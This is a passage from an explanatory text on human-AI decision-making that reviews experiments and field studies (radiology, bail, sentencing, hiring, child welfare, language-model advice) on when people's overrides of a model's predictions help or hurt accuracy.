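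Researchers use the terms *complementary performance* and *synergy* for cases where a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. An organisation that cares only about accuracy needs this to justify using both, since it could otherwise leave the decision to whichever is more accurate.

### Errors caught and correct predictions discarded

Take again the 100 invented applicants on whom the officer and the model are both right in 60 cases, only the model in 20, only the officer in 10, and neither in 10. Alone, she is right on 70 and the model on 80. Let *a* be the share of correct advice she adopts after a wrong first answer, and *b* the share of wrong advice she resists after a right one. Then

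joint accuracy = 60 + 20a + 10b

The formula assumes that she keeps any answer that matches the model's. She therefore gets the 60 cases that both got right and misses the 10 that both got wrong, so she can't score more than 90.

| How the officer behaves | a | b | Errors caught | Correct predictions discarded | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
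| Always follows the model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Switches in half of the disagreements | 0.6 | 0.7 | 7 | 8 | 79 |
| Rarely overrides | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 79 |
| Overrides more, and more selectively | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 81 |
| Always knows who is right | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Each score equals the model's 80, plus the errors she fixes, minus the correct predictions she discards. Overriding therefore raises her score above the model's only if she fixes more errors than she discards correct predictions. If she were more accurate than the model, she would instead have to beat the score she would get alone, which she would do if the model helped her fix more mistakes than it caused her to make.

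Someone who can't tell when the model is right switches equally often whether it is right or wrong. If she adopts 60% of the correct advice, she also adopts 60% of the wrong advice and resists only 40% of it, so a + b = 1. Her score is then

60 + 20a + 10(1 − a) = 70 + 10a

which never exceeds the model's 80. To beat both, she needs a sum above 1, but that isn't always enough. In the third row of the table the sum is 1.3, and she still scores one point less than the model.

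In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the sum was 1.01, but people can do much better. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from people who discussed questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with one of two language models from 2024. In the 1,395 cases where only the person's first answer or only the AI's was right, the sum was 1.47. This figure is approximate because the researchers judged the AI by how it usually answered the question alone, not by what it told that person. People working with the stronger model, GPT-4o, outperformed both people alone (55.5% correct) and GPT-4o alone (71%).

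### A pair that beat both

Bansal and colleagues' experiments, in which people judged reviews and answered law school test questions, are a case of complementary performance. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the data and found that on book reviews, people alone were right 87.7% of the time, the AI alone 84%, and people with the AI 91.2%. Their figures imply that out of every 100 reviews, people with the AI caught about 11 of its 16 errors and rejected about 4 of its 84 correct predictions.

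But people working alone would have judged about 13 of those 16 reviews correctly, so the advice made them worse at the cases where the AI needed correcting. The same happened on all 23 reviews and questions that the AI got wrong across the three tasks. People with the AI did better overall because it helped them on the many more cases it got right.

People working with the AI also missed most of the possible gain. Riedl and Weidmann compared them with an ideal team that takes the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise does as well as people alone. Participants achieved 38% of the ideal team's improvement over the better of people alone and the AI alone on book reviews, 36% on beer reviews and 21% on the law school test. The law school result may not carry over to other questions of the same kind, because it is based on only 20 questions. Allowing for that, participants' estimated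 advantage on the test over the better of the two is 4.2 percentage points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9.

### Errors on different cases

The officer can improve on the model only in cases where she is right and it is wrong. Her 70% accuracy and the model's 80% don't determine how many such cases there are. If she is right only on applicants the model also gets right, the best possible joint score is 80%, and her judgement adds nothing. If the two never err on the same applicant, then out of 100 applicants there are 20 that only she gets right and 30 that only the model gets right, so the best possible joint score is 100%. To reach it, she has to know which of them is wrong whenever they disagree. If she picks between the two answers without knowing this, she will score between 70% and 80% on average in either situation.

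A person using a model will find it hard to outperform both the model and her own unaided judgement if she doesn't know how good the model is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) analyse a person who combines her own numerical forecast with an AI model's. If she knew exactly how the model's forecasts related to the truth, she could benefit from any new information in them. Otherwise, she needs a rule for combining them with her own that helps her at every level of model quality she considers possible.

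Such a rule exists if the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat related to the truth and the two sets of errors are not positively correlated. It is even better if the AI tends to guess too low when she guesses too high. If the errors are positively correlated, a safe rule exists only when

γ < δ × (noise in her forecasts / total variation in her forecasts)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between her errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. The more their errors coincide, the more accurate the AI, or the less accurate she, has to be before she can safely use it.

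Byun and Wilder then compared forecasts by people and language models on real questions about future events and social science, and found that the two groups' errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to look for factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. Byun and Wilder also use the easier standard, which only requires a person with a model to do better than she would alone.

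A fixed rule for combining two opinions can't replace knowing which one is wrong. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider yes-or-no questions on which every party gives well-calibrated probabilities. They prove that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a decision, such as going with whoever is more confident, will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless it practically always defers to the same one. The result leaves room for one arrangement that is guaranteed to avoid this, in which one party steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors.

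### Why a better model leaves less room for overrides

As a model improves, a person has fewer of its errors to catch and more correct predictions that she could discard. The table shows this for an officer who is right on 70 of 100 applicants, assuming her errors are independent of the model's. The last column gives the share of wrong advice she must resist to match the model's accuracy if she adopts 90% of the correct advice.

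| Model right | Only the model right | Only the officer right | Most she can add to the better score | Wrong advice she must resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 10% |
| 80 | 24 | 14 | 14 | 17% |
| 90 | 27 | 7 | 7 | 39% |
| 95 | 28.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 81% |

If she adopts only 80% of the correct advice from the best of these models, she discards 5.7 correct predictions per 100 applicants. She can catch at most 3.5 errors per 100 applicants, which is too few to make up for that loss.

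Even a model that makes many errors can be hard to improve on. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 advised them, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right for 75% of them. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice. About two-thirds of these overrides rejected correct advice and the rest fixed errors, so participants were right only 62% to 67% of the time across the four versions of the display.

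The most accurate group followed 77% of the correct advice and overrode 35% of the wrong advice. To match the AI's accuracy while following the same share of correct advice, they would have had to override 68% of the wrong advice. The experiment had no group that worked without advice, so it doesn't show whether the AI helped them.

### What the 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 74 papers with 370 comparisons. They used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A negative number in the third column of the table means the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

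| Comparisons included | Number | Pair against the better of the two | Pair against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Making decisions | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |

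The average loss is small by the usual conventions, and results varied a lot. In 140 of the 315 comparisons that measured the accuracy of decisions, the pair did better than both the person alone and the AI alone. When pairs were always compared with the AI, they did 0.30 better, though with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so the average loss does not mean that pairs generally did worse than the AI.

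The test is also slightly biased against the pair, because the researchers used the same results to decide whether the person or the AI was better. When the two are about equally good, luck partly decides which scores higher, and the pair is then compared with the luckier one. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger gains, which can happen when studies that find no benefit go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared the pair with the better of the two.

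Creating content means producing open-ended work, such as a text or an image. The gain on these tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that an AI can do well while a person supplies the ideas. But in one of the experiments, AI-drafted summaries that people edited scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves and 4.7 for the AI's.

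Explanations made no significant difference. Pairs fell short of the better party by 0.25 in studies where people saw explanations and by 0.21 in studies where they didn't. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference either (0.12 with it and 0.29 without). The studies also differed in other ways, but the result for explanations agrees with the experiments that assigned them at random. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to focus instead on who is better at the task, what kind of task it is, and how people and AI divide the work.

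### Why did pairs do better when people were better?

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, produced opposite results on two tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

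On the hotel reviews, the AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they would have been more accurate if they had copied all its answers. On the birds, people with the AI clearly beat both people alone and the AI alone. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better than an AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. That skill would matter because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis.

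The pattern could also arise without any difference in skill, because people tend to give their own answers too much weight. Suppose someone adopts 50% of correct advice and resists 80% of wrong advice, whatever the task. On the 100 applicants, where the model is better, she scores 60 + 10 + 8 = 78, two below the model. If the two middle groups were swapped, so that she alone was right on 20 and the model alone on 10, she would score 60 + 5 + 16 = 81, one more than she would alone. Her reluctance to change her answers lowers her score when the model is better and raises it when she is. The averages that Vaccaro and colleagues collected are consistent with both explanations.

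### Have newer studies changed the result?

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly tested older kinds of AI, and their results improved over time. The average difference between a person with a model and the better of the two alone was −0.56 in studies from 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. If that trend had continued, studies of newer systems would show clear gains.

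On average, a person with a model does not outperform both. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a meta-analysis that AI agents conduct and update. The agents search for peer-reviewed experiments on generative AI, select which to include and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had included 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

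The second figure comes from a small part of the literature, because only 54 of roughly 450 experiments measured the AI alone. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the loss to 0.20. The agents may also have made mistakes. When an AI from another company rechecked samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 90% of the agents' decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full texts, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks used equally small samples.

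Unlike the 2024 analysis, the new one links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. This may be only because the explanations made people agree more often with an AI that was better than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many other factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas for new experiments.

### Did participants get a chance to learn?

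In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most participants had no way to find out when to trust the AI. They went back to all 74 papers and recorded how each experiment worked. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, without practice. Participants were told the correct answers during the main task in only 10 of the 74 papers, and none of those 10 compared people who received this feedback with people who didn't.

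The table shows their estimates of how pairs did against the better of the two, again in standard deviations.

| Studies | With feedback | Without feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

Across all the studies, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. Berger and colleagues measure its strength with a Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds that feedback matters. The factor is 2.4, so someone who started with even odds would now think there was about a 70% chance. Among studies with explanations the factor is 21, which is strong evidence. Among studies without explanations, they found no sign that feedback mattered. They conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback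 how far to rely on the AI.

That conclusion goes further than the data support. The estimate for feedback combined with explanations rests on 24 comparisons from four papers, and its interval includes zero. One of the four papers is by Bansal and colleagues. The people and AI in that study were evenly matched, which left more room for complementary performance, and they did just as well without explanations. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis, adjusting for other features of the studies one at a time, and the association with feedback stayed positive. But adjusting for whether the person or the AI was better doesn't account for how close the two were.

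Ahn and colleagues varied feedback in their experiments and found that it had little effect on accuracy, but their AI was better than the participants, so the result may differ where people have more to contribute. Berger and colleagues examined three data sets that recorded every decision, and found that participants gradually learned to agree with a better AI only if the task gave them useful signals. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Even if feedback helps in those experiments, many workplaces couldn't provide it in the same way, because outcomes arrive late or never.

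### Rare errors and artificial tasks

A reviewer of an early version of the 2024 study objected in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that average accuracy may be the wrong standard if people are there to prevent disasters. The reviewer wrote that algorithms may well beat people on average at reading scans or setting bail, but that we keep people involved because we worry about rare and serious failures.

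In an invented example, a model makes 20 errors on 1,000 scans, with two missed tumours and 18 false alarms. With a doctor's help it makes 30 errors, with one missed tumour and 29 false alarms. The pair is less accurate, but if a missed tumour does as much harm as 100 false alarms, the pair's errors do as much harm as 129 false alarms and the model's do as much as 218. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point in the published version and recommend measures that weigh errors by the harm they do. The argument still depends on people catching the rare errors, and the reviewer offers no evidence that they do. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians became much less accurate when a model was biased.

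The choice of tasks may also have affected the average. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that people and AI can each do alone, which leaves out work that neither could manage without the other. They also warn that researchers may have studied arrangements that differ from those used in practice. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 comparisons came from artificial laboratory or online settings, and that participants never had to divide their attention between two tasks.

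## What happens when professionals override models at work?

Studies of bail judges and hiring managers found that professionals tend to make worse decisions when they override a working model. But some judges reliably improve on the model, and workers at a child welfare hotline caught many scores that a technical fault had made too low. Unlike the crowdworkers in most experiments, these professionals are trained and make decisions that affect someone's liberty, health or job. They also often have *private information*, facts about a case that the model doesn't use, such as a letter about an applicant's one bad year.

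### Radiologists and an AI that beat most of them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment under conditions close to ordinary work with 227 professional radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists examined chest X-rays of past patients, estimated the probability of each condition and said whether it needed follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray, so only radiologists who were shown the history could take it into account.

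Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. When they saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own estimates towards them, but their average error did not change significantly. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this, because the participants were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the scans, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

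Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. The AI improved radiologists' assessments when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worsened them when it gave an intermediate one. More information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly, since she can ignore a prediction that doesn't help. The radiologists must therefore have been combining the AI's evidence with their own incorrectly.

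### Counting the same evidence twice

To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues worked with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. New evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often such evidence occurs in patients with the condition than in patients without it. In logarithms, with a weight on each part:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)

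Someone who reasons perfectly gives her own evidence and the AI's prediction a weight of 1 each (b = d = 1), and calculates the prediction's likelihood ratio given what she has already seen. The researchers estimated that radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's a weight of 0.26. With a weight of 0.26, a prediction that seems to justify multiplying the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 1.8.

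A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight loses part of its benefit but still improves her estimate, so underweighting can't by itself explain the harm. The harm comes when she treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own, although both come largely from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call this *signal dependence neglect*.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a prominent shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 50% chance that this patient has it. The AI gives 30%. She should lower her estimate, because the AI has processed the same shadow and usually gives 60% for X-rays with such a shadow. If she instead treats the prediction as independent evidence, she compares 30% with the 10% base rate, multiplies her odds by 3.9 and arrives at 79%. Even if she gives the prediction a weight of only 0.26, her estimate rises to 59%.

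The radiologists behaved much like this. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. The table groups the cases by what happens if someone ignores the overlap. Error is the distance between the stated probability and the specialists' verdict (0 or 1), so a negative change is an improvement.

| If someone ignores the overlap, the AI's evidence points | Share of cases | Actual change in error | Estimated change with perfect use |
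|---|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and no further than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| In the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The actual changes nearly cancel out when weighted by how common each kind of case is. Perfect use of the predictions would have reduced the error by about 0.08, roughly a third of the average error. That figure comes from a statistical model of the radiologists' beliefs, so the gain in practice may be smaller.

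Still, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, though neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which ones would. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis of their data, Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which found larger gains among radiologists whose beliefs about their own accuracy were better calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues propose giving most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, but not both.

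### Using an AI tool for two years

Radiologists who work with a tool every day may learn how to use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an approved tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. It is reasonable to doubt positive findings more if clots are rare, because a larger share of them will then be false alarms, as most positive results in breast cancer screening are.

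The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or started checking it less carefully. Agreement rates can't show which. Each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled, while reading speed and patient mortality held steady. This is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of diagnosis because many patients survive a missed clot or an unnecessary treatment.

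Some radiologists rejected half of the tool's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, at least one group was rejecting too many findings or accepting too many.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Studies of bail decisions face the *selective labels problem*, meaning that the decision under study determines which outcomes researchers can see. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether he returns and whether the police arrest him again, but if the judge detains him, nobody learns what he would have done if released.

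The problem matters because an algorithm would release some people whom a judge detained, and researchers can't assume that those people would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score. The judge may have released only defendants with a steady job or a supportive family, which the score leaves out. In that case, judging the detained defendants by the released ones would underestimate their risk.

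Agarwal and colleagues avoided the problem by having specialists assess every patient, but had to use expert opinion instead of outcomes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges. Courts often assign cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can use an algorithm to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for detention, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. All of these people were released, so the researchers know every outcome they need. But the method can't test what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even the lenient judge detained.

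Kleinberg's team also simulated a policy in which an algorithm decided whom to detain. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that the results suggested this policy could reduce crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. The simulation doesn't show what happens when judges see an algorithm's recommendation and may reject it.

### Judges who override a bail algorithm

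*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who could override a simple algorithm's recommendations to release or detain defendants. The algorithm added up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions. The study covered 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

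A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, which doesn't make her a worse predictor. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

effect of her discretion = misconduct rate among those she released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had chosen the same number

Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again. To estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100%, where every defendant's outcome would be known. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at different levels of leniency. The estimates depend on extending the line correctly, but a more cautious version of the method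 gave a similar result.

The judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with an interval from roughly 78% to 100%. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that estimate is much less certain (roughly 41% to 97%).

The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if everyone had been released. Among the 83% who were released, the rate was 15.9%. These figures imply a rate of about 9% for the detained defendants, which would mean the judges jailed safer people than they released. But a small error in the 14.7% estimate would greatly change the rate for detained defendants, which could plausibly be as high as 20%.

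The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it at least as often as their colleagues did, and luck doesn't explain their results, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half. They seem to have differed from their colleagues in how they used facts the algorithm ignored. Judges received these facts in a report, which could include a court officer's note that the defendant might threaten a witness. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' decisions from only the facts the algorithm used. The better judges outperformed this model, so the extra facts apparently helped them. The weaker judges did worse than the model, much as the students at Illinois predicted grades worse than the formulas that imitated them.

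The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the aggravating factors that officers had recorded. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, partly because their estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rank the judges reliably.

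In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. This provides some of the missing field evidence on accountability, and it suggests that judges under public scrutiny follow recommendations more often without getting better at choosing when to.

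### Judges with more than one goal

Bail judges in that city may consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to evaluate their decisions by how much misconduct follows. Judges who sentence offenders may also consider how much blame the offender deserves. Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, which introduced risk scores in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison and allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders.

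Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of the recommendations by comparing people whose scores were just above or below a cutoff. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges imprisoned more than half of the nonviolent offenders for whom the guidelines recommended an alternative. Overall, high-risk offenders received longer sentences and low-risk offenders received shorter ones, while total imprisonment for nonviolent crimes stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

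Part of the reason is that judges were lenient with young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. The scores increased young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points. A judge who is lenient with a high-scoring 19-year-old may agree that he is likely to reoffend but put mercy first, so it would be a mistake to count her override as a prediction error. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that always following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened young people's sentences.

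They suspect that earlier studies of bail made this mistake and exaggerated how badly judges predict. Angelova and colleagues checked for it by analysing defendants of different ages, races and charges separately, and found similar results. Leniency towards the young is therefore unlikely to explain their main finding.

Judges' discretion in Virginia protected some vulnerable people, but it also helped widen racial disparities in the courts where the scores had most influence. Judges there were more often lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

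A recommendation can also change the consequences of a decision for the judge. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. A low score gives a judge some protection because she can point to it later. This might explain why sentences for sex offenders became shorter on average, although the guidelines used the scores only to permit longer ones. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She also thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences of certain decisions for judges, in which case a judge can follow a model without believing that it predicts better than she does.

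### Hiring managers and a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred, using what they had learned from interviews and CVs.

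Among workers whose jobs had ended, half had left within about three months, so the companies cared a great deal about how long people stayed. The test helped, and new employees stayed about 25% longer after a workplace introduced it, even though managers were free to ignore it.

The researchers then asked whether managers ignored it for good reasons. They counted a violation each time a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired, and divided by the largest number of violations possible:

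exception rate = violations / most violations possible

Suppose a manager has three green and two yellow applicants for two jobs, and hires one of each. She has chosen the yellow applicant over two greens, which counts as two violations. If she had hired both yellows, she would have chosen each over three greens, making six violations. Her exception rate is therefore 2/6, or 33%. The average rate in the study, which covered 445 managers, was 22%.

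Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody knows how long a rejected green applicant would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared managers instead. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those hires should have stayed longer, so the result suggests that many exceptions reflected bias or mistakes.

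At the companies that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions raised it, as they might have if managers were giving up some months of employment in exchange for better workers. A more serious weakness is that the researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hires a yellow applicant after a green one declines the job appears to have made an exception. If green applicants refuse more often at unpleasant workplaces, where people also leave sooner, the comparison will make exceptions look worse than they are. The researchers tried to limit this problem by comparing managers at the same location, but they did not randomly assign how much freedom each manager had.

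### Child welfare workers and faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. For the highest-risk cases, the system also displayed a flag, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong values, often zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were too low or too high.

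In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault to test whether workers followed incorrect scores. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. Workers investigated almost 60% of the cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15 if the score was too low, and about 30% if it was right or too high. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

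Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and still investigated 57% of those the system had flagged by mistake. They avoided omission errors better than commission errors, as the aviation research uses those terms. This may be partly because rejecting a flag required a supervisor's approval, while investigating a case with a low score did not.

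The workers took some account of the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that it would have flagged if it had worked properly, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They could also hear the caller's account and open the original records, which still had the correct values, so they could correct for the fault without knowing about it. For example, a worker who read that a family had been investigated several times before would have been worried whatever score the tool showed.

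### When did overrides carry information?

The table compares the settings. The last column matters because researchers judged the decisions by different standards.

| Setting | What people knew beyond the model's inputs | What their discretion did | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Clinical history | Kept most of the AI's possible benefit from reaching patients | Opinion of five specialists |
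| Bail | Officers' notes and details of the charges | Raised misconduct for about 90% of judges, lowered it for 10% | Missed court dates and new arrests |
| Sentencing | Circumstances and degree of blame | Protected young people, with no clear fall in reoffending | Reoffending and imprisonment |
| Hiring | Interviews and CVs | Went with shorter employment | Length of employment |
| Child welfare | The call and correct records | Partly corrected faulty scores | The score without the fault |

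People had private information in every setting, so having it doesn't explain why overrides helped in some and hurt in others. The hotline model's inputs were wrong and the workers could look up the right ones, an advantage that the judges and managers lacked. A worker who finds three earlier investigations in a record where the model used zero is checking a fact, while a judge who thinks a defendant seems more dangerous than his score is making a prediction, a task on which formulas have usually matched or beaten experts since Meehl's time.

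The child welfare study also held workers to a lower standard than the study of judges did. De-Arteaga and colleagues call a score wrong if it differs from the score the model would have given when working properly. They show that workers could do better than a malfunctioning model, often by reaching the decision that the working model's score would have supported. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a model that was working as designed, and most judges did worse than the model. Both findings can be true of the same people. A hotline worker might make decisions slightly worse in ordinary months and prevent serious harm in the month when the software fails.

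It is uncertain whether she could still do so after years with the tool. The workers in Allegheny County had learned to assess cases before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would be as good at it. There is a similar concern about the radiologists who came to accept more of their tool's positive findings. They may have learned when the tool was right, but if they had only become used to agreeing with it, they would probably miss a new fault.

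## What changes when the advice is a fluent answer from a language model?

People who consult a language model usually adopt its answer, often even when it is wrong. In experiments with errors planted in the model's answers, many became less accurate than people who had no model, and more confident. But experienced quiz players used such advice well. Doctors often lose accuracy because they leave out the model's good suggestions.

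The admissions officer's model gives her a number, such as 40. It does one job, so the school can check its predictions against past results and tell her how accurate it is. A language model would give her a paragraph recommending that she reject the applicant, with reasons. It would also answer questions about tax or a rash in the same assured tone, but its accuracy on one subject is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

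Chatbots usually give supporting details with an answer, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. These details are meant to show that the answer is correct, but they don't necessarily reflect how the model arrived at it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) adds that models cannot reliably signal uncertainty. The officer therefore gets reasons but usually no usable confidence level. She may also ask the model before she has read the file, and then she has no view of her own to weigh against the answer.

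### When the model is almost always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people stop admitting ignorance when they can ask a model. In five experiments, 3,132 online participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. If the advice had been good, following it would have been sensible, and the results could not have shown whether people had stopped judging for themselves.

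In one experiment with 310 people, those without the model declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. Across all the groups with no money at stake, access to the model lowered accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%. So people used the model's answers to fill gaps in their knowledge, but also in place of some answers they would have got right. In one experiment, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without the model and 76 with it.

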